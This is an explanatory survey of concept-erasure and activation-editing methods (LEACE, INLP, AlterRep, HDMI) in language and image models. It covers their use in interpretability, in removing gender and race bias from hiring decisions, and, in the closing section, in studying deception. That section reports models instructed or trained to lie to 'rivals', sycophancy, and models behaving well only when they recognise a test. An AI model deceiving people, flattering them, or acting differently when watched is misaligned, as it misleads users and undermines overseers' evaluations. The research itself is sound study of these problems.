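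This check doesn't suit LEACE, because LEACE can never increase the Mahalanobis distance if both use the same data. The distance is the length of the activation after centring and whitening, and LEACE removes part of that whitened activation. In the network that ignores the concept, LEACE moves h₁ exactly to its average, so the edited activation looks more typical than any natural one. Measuring the distance to the nearest natural activation would reveal the gap. Grant and colleagues also report measures of this kind.

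Even with a better measure of distance, we can't distinguish disruption from reliance by the size of the effect. If the output is h₂ + h₁, setting h₁ to 0 also produces an unusual activation and a large effect, but here the output does depend on the concept. If we classified every such case as pernicious, we would discard evidence of reliance.

Retraining after erasure tests whether the remaining information is enough for the task. If performance recovers, the original layers may have mishandled the edited activations, but the retrained layers may also have learned to use something new. *LEACE* gives an example in which gender was erased from a model's activations for biographies. An occupation classifier then had a gap of 0.084 between women and men in how often it correctly recognised each occupation. Refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%,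 but widened the gap to 0.158. A retrained classifier can therefore behave quite differently from the one it replaces, so its performance shows what information a model could use, but not whether the original model used it.

A more limited form of retraining avoids this problem. After applying LEACE, a researcher can freeze every weight and fit only the constant vector that, when added to all the edited activations, best restores the model's original predictions. The concept stays linearly erased, because adding a constant doesn't change any covariance. In the network that ignores the concept, adding 1 to h₁ removes the disruption. In the network that outputs h₂ + h₁, no constant can restore the original predictions. Any damage that remains is better evidence of reliance than the raw effect of erasure, although Li and Janson caution that even the best constant may convey some misleading information.

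## How erasure compares with swapping the concept and with known answers

In most erasure experiments, researchers don't know beforehand whether the model relies on the concept, so they can't check the result against a known answer. As a partial substitute, they can change the concept's value in the activation instead of deleting it, and see whether the output changes as predicted. They can also change the concept in the input and see whether the model responds as the erasure result suggested it would.

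### How to swap a concept

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced a swap called AlterRep, which uses the directions that INLP finds. INLP sets the activation's component along each direction to zero. AlterRep instead gives each component the sign that matches the desired value of the concept and multiplies it by a strength α.

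For example, suppose the first two entries of the activation (2, −1, 5) carry grammatical number, with positive values meaning plural and negative values meaning singular. With α = 1, the plural version is (2, 1, 5) and the singular version is (−2, −1, 5). INLP would give (0, 0, 5), which is halfway between them.

Gradient-based edits adjust the activation to make a nonlinear probe predict the desired value, while changing no entry by more than a set limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step that moves every entry by the full limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several such procedures.

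Patching needs no probe. A researcher runs the model on a matched input, such as "the boys with the keys" instead of "the boy with the keys", and copies an activation from that run into the original one. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, say the test is whether the output then changes as the hypothesis predicts. The model computed the inserted activation itself. However, patching a whole activation copies everything that differs between the two runs, which may include more than grammatical number.

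An ideal eraser, which removes a concept completely and preserves as much else as possible, can also be used to swap the concept's value. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) shows that such an eraser sends an activation and its counterparts with other values to the same point. Suppose plural activations equal n + 3 and singular ones equal n − 3, where n is unrelated information. The eraser turns both into n. Reversing the erasure for the singular then gives n − 3, which is the singular counterpart of the plural activation.

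Deletion therefore moves an activation only part of the way towards the concept's other value, possibly to a point that no ordinary input produces, while the swap moves it to a point typical of that value. The theory assumes that a classifier can always tell which value the original activation had. It also allows many ways of matching activations to counterparts, and Saillenfest favours those that keep the shift between groups roughly constant.

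### What a swap adds

A swap lets researchers predict the direction of a change. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose verbs. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the clause "the officers love", so it should be "is", to agree with "skater". If BERT uses the boundary, marking the missing verb as inside the clause should make "are" more likely, and marking it as outside should favor "is".

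General damage to the activation can't easily explain these opposite effects, because it would tend to increase errors in both cases. Deleting the boundary gives only one result, and damage could explain any increase in errors.

To avoid changing the verb's number directly, the researchers found the boundary directions using only past-tense sentences, where verbs such as "liked" have the same form in the singular and plural. Probes could detect the boundary in every layer, but changing it affected the verb as English grammar predicts only in the middle layers. In one version of BERT, directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, which suggests that the model represents the boundary in a fairly general way.

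A swap can also reveal reliance that deletion misses, as it did in the toy model that chose between "leave" and "departure".

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) directly compares swaps and erasers by measuring what each edit does to the activations. It uses validation probes, trained on ordinary activations and kept separate from the probes used to make the edits.

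Completeness measures how close the validation probe's prediction is to the intended one. Let p be the probe's probabilities after the edit and p* the intended probabilities. The distance D between them is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a concept with k values:

completeness of a swap = 1 − D(p, p*)

completeness of an erasure = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · D(p, p*)

p* gives the new value a probability of 1 for a swap and gives every value the same probability for an erasure. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 after a swap to plural, completeness is 0.8. With the same probe output after an erasure, D is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

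Selectivity measures how little the edit changes a validation probe's prediction for a different concept. Let q and q′ be that probe's probabilities before and after the edit, and let m be the largest distance that any edit could have produced from q:

selectivity = 1 − D(q, q′) / m

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0.

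Canby and colleagues applied these measures to BERT, using Wikipedia sentences with a hidden verb. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should be "locks" rather than "lock" because the subject, "boy", is singular. The grammatical number of "keys" doesn't affect the verb, so it served as the concept that the edit should leave alone. They balanced the validation probes' training data so that the two nouns' numbers were independent, which kept the probes from using one to predict the other.

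The table shows the results in the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Edit | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
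| R-LACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient-based swaps did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two erasers, INLP and R-LACE, came last in nearly all layers. Canby and colleagues conclude that erasure is far less reliable than swapping and may not be a good way to study what a model uses. But in the last layer, INLP was only slightly behind PGD, and both erasers were more selective than any swap. Their reliability was low only because their completeness was low.

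### Why the erasers scored so low

Completeness was low partly because INLP and R-LACE remove only linear information, while the validation probes in the table were nonlinear. With linear probes, both erasers scored higher on completeness, but the methods' ranking stayed the same.

Another reason is that the measure can give a low score to an eraser that has removed the concept completely. Suppose an edit makes the activation independent of number, and the validation probe outputs "85% singular" for every sentence. The probe no longer distinguishes singular subjects from plural ones, yet D is 0.35 and completeness is only 0.3. About 70% of the subjects in the data were singular, and a probe that output that proportion for every sentence would give a perfect eraser a completeness of only 0.6.

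Canby and colleagues require equal probabilities because a validation probe should show what the activation represents, and an activation with no information about number shouldn't favour either value. They accept that their probes weren't trained on such activations, and point out that English has no noun whose number has been "nullified". They attribute the low scores more to this problem with the idea of deletion than to INLP or R-LACE.

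Like the validation probe, the model's later layers learned only from ordinary activations. A low score is therefore a useful warning that those layers may treat an erased activation as clearly singular or plural. But it doesn't show that information about number remains. A researcher has to train a new probe on the edited activations to find that out.

The study edited only one concept, the subject's grammatical number, and didn't test LEACE. LEACE usually changes the activation less than INLP does, so it might be more selective, but it's hard to predict how complete it would be by this measure.

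Canby and colleagues also report that more reliable edits generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. AlterRep, which swaps the concept, removed nearly all of BERT's original 98.6% accuracy at most settings. But a larger drop doesn't show that swapping is a better test than erasure. A perfect swap should bring accuracy close to zero, because the model would choose the wrong verb every time. After a perfect erasure, a model that guessed at random would still be right half the time.

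### Results on a larger model

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, used the same measures on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and on Pythia 70M, which is smaller than BERT. They introduced hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), which edits activations without a probe. To change a subject from singular to plural, HDMI adjusts the activation to raise the model's score for "are" and lower its score for "is".

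Lowering the competing word's score matters because the two words' scores can rise together. When the researchers only raised the target's score, completeness on Llama fell from 0.94 to 0.74.

On sentences like those used with BERT, HDMI's reliability was 0.87 for Llama and 0.89 for Pythia. AlterRep's was 0.77 and 0.49, and FGSM's was 0.42 and 0.61. But on one test of how Llama handles questions and similar constructions, HDMI scored 0.63 and FGSM scored 0.96. AlterRep's large lead over FGSM in BERT's last layer therefore doesn't hold for every model and task.

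HDMI's high scores are weak evidence about what a model relies on, because the edit pushes the activation towards a chosen answer and can change the verb whether or not the model normally uses the subject's number. The validation probe doesn't resolve this. The researchers made most of their edits in the last layer, where a probe trained on correct sentences will probably classify an activation that favours "are" as plural, because plural subjects and plural verbs always occur together in those sentences. Khorasani and colleagues didn't test any erasers, so their results don't show whether erasure compares better with swapping when the model is larger.

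### Changing the concept in the input

Validation probes can show whether an edit did what the researcher intended, but not whether the resulting conclusion about the model is right. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark that tests the conclusion. They wrote a causal model that specifies how concepts affect one another, then had GPT-4o turn each set of values into a text.

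In the disease-detection data, the causal model samples a disease (migraine, sinusitis or influenza), which affects seven symptoms. GPT-4o then uses a given story outline and set of personal details to write a post in which a patient describes those symptoms. To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one symptom, update anything that depends on it, and generate the post again with the same outline, details and random values. The true effect of the change is the difference between the tested model's predictions for the two posts.

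They estimated the same effect with LEACE by comparing the model's predictions before and after erasing the symptom. Error distance measures how far an estimate is from the true effect, so a perfect score is 0. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on the probability of each disease, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives averages for the three models they tested LEACE on.

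| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned model | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching finds existing posts that resemble the original but differ in the symptom, and compares the model's predictions for them. LEACE did much worse than matching, with order-faithfulness about the same as random guessing. It did somewhat better at ranking the symptoms by their average importance, putting 12 to 14 of the 21 pairs in the right order, compared with 17 to 19 for matching.

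Toker and colleagues used LEACE only on the disease data because they needed concepts that can be absent. A patient can have no fever, so they treated erasing fever as removing the symptom. Their other datasets include concepts such as gender and race, which only change from one value to another. Erasing gender doesn't turn a woman into a man, so there is no counterfactual text to compare the erasure with.

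Even for symptoms, erasure differs from absence, because LEACE moves patients with a symptom to the overall average rather than to the average for patients without it. If half of all patients have a headache, LEACE moves those who do about halfway to the no-headache average, but if 90% have one, it moves them only a tenth of the way. LEACE could therefore make a common symptom look less important than a rare one even if the model gives them equal weight. This mismatch probably explains some of LEACE's poor score, so the result is better evidence against using LEACE to predict the effect of changing an input than against using it to test whether a model needs a concept.

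The quality of the counterfactual texts matters too. The second method in the table, which used a language model to rewrite each post with a different symptom, did about as badly as LEACE. This kind of rewriting had beaten matching on an older benchmark where people wrote the reference texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the small edits people make, but that these edits may differ from the changes the causal model would produce.

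Changing an input can also affect the output through other concepts. In the benchmark's data on job applicants, gender affects education and work experience. Changing an applicant's gender can therefore change their education, so the output of a model that uses only education could change too. To test for reliance on gender itself, a researcher would have to keep education and experience fixed. The AION-1 experiment has a similar limitation, because replacing a galaxy with a blob in the images removed more than the galaxy's extent.

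### Where swaps fail

Unlike erasure, a swap leaves the activation with a value for the concept, but that value can fall outside the natural range. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, which would turn (2, −1, 5) into (8, 4, 5) or (−8, −4, 5). If no real word has values that large, later layers may respond to the size of the edit as well as to the concept.

Swaps also share many of erasure's other weaknesses. A swap can change correlated concepts along with the target, and later layers can recover the original value from the activations at another word, such as "boy" in "The boy with the keys ___ the door".

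Concepts with many values need many tests. With 18 parts of speech, a researcher can change each word's label in 17 ways, and the model may respond to some changes but not others. Davies and Khakzar also point out that, with any intervention, if editing either of two concepts has the same effect on the output, a researcher can't tell from the size of the effect which one the model was using.

### Choosing a test

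The right test depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Question | Test | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Would the model answer differently if the input were different? | Change the concept in the input | Whether other concepts changed too |
| Does the output vary with the concept as represented at this layer? | Swap the value in both directions | Whether the output moves in the predicted direction each time |
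| Where does the model carry the difference between two inputs? | Patch activations from a matched input | Whether the inputs differ only in the concept |
| Can the model do the task without the concept at this layer? | Erase the concept | Whether a new probe can recover it, and whether the edit disrupted later layers |

Running both a swap and an erasure can help explain a result. If the swap changes the output as predicted but the erasure has no effect, the model probably relies on the concept but can do without it. If the erasure changes the output but swaps in both directions don't, the erasure may have disrupted later layers, as in the small network that ignored h₁. Before accepting that explanation, the researcher should check that the swap changed the concept and didn't miss a copy that the eraser removed.

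## Erasing gender and other protected attributes to remove bias

An employer who erases gender from a résumé-screening model usually wants to stop its decisions from depending on gender, whether or not they did before, rather than to learn how the model works. This changes which flaws in the erasure matter. Pushing activations outside their natural range can mislead an experimenter, but an employer can accept it if the decisions remain good. Traces of gender that the model doesn't use are also harmless, unless someone later retrains part of the model and that part learns to use them.

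### The biographies experiment

Researchers often test erasers on a collection of short online biographies, labelled with each person's gender and one of 28 occupations. For *LEACE*, they took BERT's vector for each biography and used a linear classifier to predict the occupation. They measured bias with true positive rates. For nurses, this is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. They compared the rate for women with the rate for men in each occupation and combined the results:

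gap = √( average over occupations of (rate for women − rate for men)² )

Erasing gender with LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The bias also followed gender stereotypes less closely. Before the erasure, the classifier tended to favour women in occupations with many women. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.87 to 0.39 after the erasure.

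As mentioned earlier, retraining the classifier on the edited vectors widened the gap again, to 0.158. This undid about two thirds of the improvement in exchange for less than one point of accuracy. (*LEACE* is slightly unclear about how the researchers trained the classifier with the smaller gap, but it reports refitting as a separate step, so this was probably the original classifier.)

### How a classifier rebuilds bias

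LEACE makes the average activation across all women equal to the average across all men, but the gap compares women and men in the same occupation. Equal averages overall don't ensure equal averages within each occupation. If there were only two occupations, with different shares of women, no edit could make the averages equal both overall and within each occupation while keeping a linear signal of the occupation, as in the chest-tube example. With more occupations, an edit sometimes can, but LEACE isn't designed to.

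Suppose that 90 of 100 nurses, 10 of 100 surgeons and 50 of 100 teachers are women, and the rest are men. Along some direction, female nurses and male surgeons are at +1, male nurses and female surgeons are at −1, and all teachers are at 0. Women and men both average 80/150, so LEACE doesn't change this direction. But nurses average 0.8 and teachers average 0, so a retrained classifier can use the direction to tell them apart. It will then recognise female nurses more easily than male ones. The direction also helps to distinguish surgeons from teachers, but it makes male surgeons easier to recognise than female ones. Before the erasure, the classifier could use gender itself to help tell these professions apart, so it probably gave directions like this one less weight.

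In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that gender associations remained in word vectors after other researchers had removed the direction that separates "he" from "she". "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before the edit and grouped their edited vectors into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the unedited vectors. Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier trained on biased past decisions could learn to favour men through such stereotyped words.

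The words tested were extreme, and the edit removed only one direction chosen in advance, so the result doesn't show how much a better eraser would leave behind. But nonlinear probes can still recover gender from word vectors and biographies after LEACE, so nonlinear classifiers may be able to rebuild bias too.

More thorough erasure gives some protection against retraining but lowers accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained new nonlinear classifiers on edited vectors from the same biographies. The last column of the table gives the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women.

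| Edit | Occupation accuracy (%) | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 0.156 | 0.84 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 350 directions kept | 72.7 | 0.104 | 0.27 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 250 directions kept | 70.1 | 0.106 | 0.13 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 50 directions kept | 54.1 | 0.082 | 0.01 |
| KRaM | 51.4 | 0.065 | 0.09 |

Keeping 250 directions removed most of the stereotyped pattern but only a third of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may be sampling noise from occupations with few women or few men. Training new classifiers after the edit is still a common way to test erasers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses it to measure how much of the protected attribute remains and how useful the edited vectors are.

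### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Language models can infer race and gender from many parts of a résumé. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports tests, set in Singapore, of 18 models on anonymised résumés. The languages an applicant spoke helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer gender. Résumés whose cues suggested a Chinese or Caucasian man did better than those whose cues suggested a Malay or Indian woman. Removing names is therefore not enough to prevent bias, which is one reason to edit the activations instead.

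Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had small language models make university admissions and hiring decisions from short profiles of applicants whose names suggested their race. In Gemma 2B, they used distributed alignment search to find 500 dimensions in which swapping values between applicants changed decisions much as swapping their names did. They then tried replacing the values in these dimensions with their average over all races, and also tried deleting the dimensions.

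The bias score is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions when the same applicant has a White, Black, Latino or Asian name, multiplied by 100. It ranges from 0 to 50. In admissions, averaging lowered the score from 13.5 to 5.8, and deletion lowered it to 2.6. In hiring, averaging lowered it from 8.6 to 5.3. Deletion gave a perfect score of 0, but only because the model rejected every applicant. Deleting 500 random dimensions had the same result, so the score of 0 came from general damage to the model.

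The effect of averaging also depended on the prompt's format. When the researchers presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists, applying the dimensions found with ordinary text reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with larger models. They took 111 real résumés for IT jobs and changed only the names and pronouns. In a simple test with instructions not to discriminate, the four open models they studied had interview rates for Black and White applicants that differed by less than 2 percentage points. When the prompt also described a real company's culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps reached 12 points across the models they tested. These gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The models'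 explanations of their decisions never mentioned race or gender.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the open models at every layer and every token:

1. They computed the difference between the average activations for two groups, such as Black and White people, using a separate set of artificial texts.
2. They divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u.
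3. They found m, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u.
4. They moved every activation to that midpoint, using h′ = h − (h·u − m)u, and did the same for gender.

The edit gives all applicants the same value along u, but rescaling the entries can make u point in a different direction from the difference in averages. A linear probe might therefore still detect race elsewhere in the activation. Karvonen and Marks accept this because they aimed to change decisions, not to remove every trace of race and gender.

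The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. In another test, the researchers anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants from two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, although the artificial texts had conveyed race in other ways, such as through names.

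The table shows the side effects of the edit, with all figures as percentages before and after. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring test.

| Model | MMLU score | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
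| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this correction can't easily explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Raising the acceptance rate of half the applicants by 12 points to match the other half raises the overall rate by 6 points. Even closing gaps of that size for both race and gender would add only 12 points. The edit probably also made this model more likely to accept applicants in general.

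Moving activations to the midpoint was safer than setting their component along u to zero, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) describes zeroing the neurons that respond most strongly to demographic differences, regardless of the direction of the response. Overall bias did not fall steadily as more neurons were zeroed, and it sometimes reversed.

### Training a model not to rely on the concept

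Instead of erasing a concept, researchers can leave it in the activations and train the model not to use it. Fel and colleagues call this reliance shaping. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × average of (slope of the score along the concept's direction)²

The slope measures how fast the score changes as the activation moves along that direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a résumé's score is 3q + 2g, where q stands for qualifications and g for gender. The slope along g is 2, so the penalty is 4λ. Training pushes the weight on g towards zero, but g can stay in the activation.

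Another version multiplies the slope by the amount of the concept present. The penalty in the example is then λ times the average of (2g)², which training can also reduce by shrinking g, that is, by erasing the concept.

Fel and colleagues tested the method on the bird pictures, using a training set in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. They estimated the background's direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, the image model DINOv2 classified only 51.6% of pictures correctly for the hardest combination of bird and background. Penalties at the last layer raised this accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%.

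With some penalties, the original probe could still detect the background almost perfectly. With the most accurate penalties, that probe fell close to chance and nonlinear probes failed too, so those penalties seem to have erased the background. The researchers had to keep recomputing the direction during training, because otherwise the network began to store the background along a new direction that the penalty didn't cover.

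Reliance shaping worked better than erasure when the researchers applied each at a middle layer and let the whole network train, because later layers could then recover the background after LEACE. When they froze the image model and trained only what came after it, erasure worked about as well as shaping. The two methods also performed broadly alike in a test on chest X-rays, where the shortcut was a chest drain.

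The method also limited sycophancy in a language model. The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which normally makes it more likely to abandon its answer when a user objects. Another language model classified fewer than 1% of the training examples as sycophantic, and filtering the data helped only slightly. Penalising reliance on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its level before this training while preserving the gains on general benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters.

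A newly trained probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly, so the model could represent it without acting on it as often. But only the penalty that multiplies the slope by the amount of the concept worked well, and the researchers didn't compare it with erasure in this test. They used hiring only as an illustration, so we don't know how well the method would remove gender or racial bias from hiring decisions.

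### What a fall in bias shows about the original model

Each pair of résumés in Karvonen and Marks's main test differed only in name and pronouns, so the gap in interview rates showed, before any erasure, that the model's decisions depended on something those words conveyed. Editing the race direction closed the gap, which suggests that the dependence passed through the model's representation of race. The college test strengthens this conclusion because editing the same direction also changed the effect of a different cue.

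However, Karvonen and Marks don't report what happens when they edit unrelated directions, and shifting everyone's scores can also shrink a gap in acceptance rates. Suppose a model accepts 62% of one group and 50% of another. An edit that raises every score by the same amount might change these rates to 99% and 98%. The gap would fall from 12 points to 1, although each applicant's score would depend on race as much as before.

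The biographies experiment had no matched pairs, so it provides weaker evidence about what the original classifier used. Women's and men's biographies differ in more than gender, and LEACE also removes information correlated with gender. The gap could therefore have narrowed because the classifier had used gender, or because it had used something more common in women's biographies, such as certain hobbies.

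A model that shows no bias before or after an erasure may still be biased in other settings, as the realistic prompts showed. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for hidden bias by finding a direction that separates experts' statements from novices' statements. Changing only the user's stated demographic group shifted the activation along this direction, even where the reading level of the model's answers barely changed. In a hiring task, moving Llama 3 8B's activations towards "novice" reduced its acceptance rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. These were deliberate edits, so they don't show that the shifts caused by demographics are large enough to change decisions. But if gender has already lowered a model's estimate of an applicant's competence, erasing gender at a later layer may not undo this.

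## Erasing deception and awareness of being tested

If researchers could erase deception from a model's activations, they might make the model more honest or learn whether its false answers depend on a representation of deceiving. They could also suppress its awareness of being tested to see whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. But both concepts are much harder to label than gender or part of speech.

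### Why deception is hard to label

A linguist can label a noun by reading the sentence, but to label a statement as deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model represents as true and why it produced something else. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and denies trading. This looks deceptive, even though the system doesn't choose the denial for its effect on anyone.

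Shkolnikov proposes comparing false denials of a trade that took place, which protect the gains, with false admissions of a trade that never happened, which bring no advantage. If a model favours false denials but not false admissions, the benefit of misleading someone probably affects its answers. If it favours both, it may just be inaccurate.

Natural examples of deception are scarce. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used social pressure to push a Qwen model toward wrong answers, and it gave them on only 1 of 27 facts it could otherwise answer correctly. Researchers therefore usually instruct models to lie and label the results accordingly. In such data, the "deceptive" label nearly always coincides with a false answer and an instruction to answer wrongly, and often with a particular style of prompt. The main set of lies in *Rift* came from a role-play in which the correct answer was wrong within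 the story, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions.

A model told to lie doesn't always do so, and a probe for the instruction may not detect the lie. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained probes to recognise deceptive instructions, each time holding out one of five wordings. Two of the held-out wordings produced enough obedient and disobedient answers to compare. In the last layer, the probes distinguished lies from truthful answers with AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080, where 0.5 is chance. The first probe tended to give higher scores to lies, and the second to truthful answers.

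### One direction with two readings

Jayabahu's main experiment shows why a "truth direction" may not represent truth. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and says whether an ally or a rival is asking for it. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the bit and rivals the opposite bit. After training, the model lied to rivals in every trial tested.

In conversations with allies, the true bit always equals the answer the model is supposed to give, so the labels can't determine which of the two a truth probe trained only on these conversations reads. With rivals, the two are opposites. In the last layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

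A researcher who took this for a truth probe might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth, even though a probe trained on both kinds of conversation read the true bit perfectly from the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a retained copy of the prompt, which stated the bit, but its result still shows that the activations contained the information.

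A small example shows what erasing the ally-trained probe's direction would do. Suppose an activation contains the true bit t and the prescribed answer a, each written as +1 or −1. With allies, t = a, so the probe weights them equally and its direction is (1, 1).

| Who asks | Activation (t, a) | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Ally | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Rival | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
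| Rival | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The edit destroys the model's honest answers and leaves its lies untouched. This happens whether later layers use t or a, so the experiment can't show which one the model relies on.

Training the eraser on both kinds of conversation separates the labels, but a nonlinear layer can still work out the truth from the prescribed answer and the identity of the person asking. If r is +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, then the truth t equals a × r, where a is the prescribed answer. As in the earlier product example, any edit that keeps both a and r also keeps t.

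Jayabahu also pushed activations along each direction in a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been instructed to deceive rivals. When the true bit was 1, the rate of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% with pushes along the ally-trained direction, but only from 37% to 52% with pushes along the direction that read the truth better. When the true bit was 0, pushing along the second direction never produced a truthful answer. These results don't show that the model uses the truth, because a general push towards answering "1" would help only when the true bit is 1.

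### Attempts to remove lying

In three studies, researchers edited models that were giving false answers: Nyoma's study, *Decodability is Not Causality* (discussed earlier for its random controls), and *Can LLMs Lie?* by Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025). The table shows their main results.

| Study | Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyoma | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Subtract the average difference between lies and honest answers | Truth restored in 0 of 8 cases |
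| Nyoma | GPT-2 small, 117 million | Push towards honest answers | Correct answers rose from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three runs |
| *Decodability is Not Causality* | Gemma-2, 9 billion | Remove 16 features related to a truth probe | 90 of 800 answers changed |
| Huan and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Set 12 of 1,024 attention heads to zero | Lying fell to the model's ordinary error rate |
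| Huan and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Push towards honesty at six layers | Honest answers rose from 20% to 60% |

Nyoma concludes that a direction can be used to detect deception in these models but not to control it. Nyoma also says that this direction separates lies from honest answers across models with an AUROC of 0.93, but that figure comes from a different probe. The direction that failed to restore the truth was a simple difference in average activations within one model. The probe that scored 0.93 described each activation by its similarity to 48 reference prompts, and was trained on one family of models and tested on another. When Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts to match the lies, transfer to and from one of the three families collapsed.

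Eight cases are also very few, since an edit that restored the truth 30% of the time would still fail in all eight about 6% of the time. Another possible explanation is that the direction represents the role-play more than the lie, because adding it to honest runs produced text resembling fiction, such as "Snowfall" in place of "Everest". A direction that appears whenever a model lies can also result from the lying without helping to cause it.

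Removing the features in *Decodability is Not Causality* did change some of Gemma's answers, but it didn't make the model honest. The researchers had told Gemma to judge factual statements incorrectly. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model became slightly better at lying as instructed. That drop implies that about 74 of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

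The unedited model also did not lie consistently. A model that reliably followed the instruction to lie would have had an accuracy near zero, but Gemma answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. We therefore learn more from the experiment about how Gemma chooses between "True" and "False" than about how it deceives.

Choosing features by their alignment with the probe alone also worked poorly. Removing the 16 most aligned features, which made up 13.9% of the activation's size, changed about 6% of answers. The 16 features in the table were also chosen because the model's output was sensitive to them. Removing those changed about twice as many answers, even though they made up only 5.7% of the activation's size.

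Huan and colleagues obtained the strongest effect. They searched for the attention heads whose removal most reduced lying, using questions that Llama usually answered correctly but nearly always answered falsely when told to lie. They counted any wrong answer as a lie, even a garbled one, so a drop in lying means that the model gave more correct answers. When asked for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos, the unedited model described a cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads set to zero it described the founder of Amazon.

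These heads may carry the instruction to lie rather than a general representation of deception. Averaging over 200 examples, Huan and colleagues found that information from words such as "lie" reached the positions just before the answer at around layers 11 and 12. Blocking that transfer disrupted the lie, perhaps because a model that never receives the instruction would just answer the question.

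Their honesty direction, which they found using 200 pairs of prompts, gives some evidence of a broader effect. It also worked in conversations where the model played a salesperson with a motive to mislead, and the model could be more honest at the same level of sales. General knowledge declined only slightly, with accuracy on one standard test falling from 61.3% to 59.7%.

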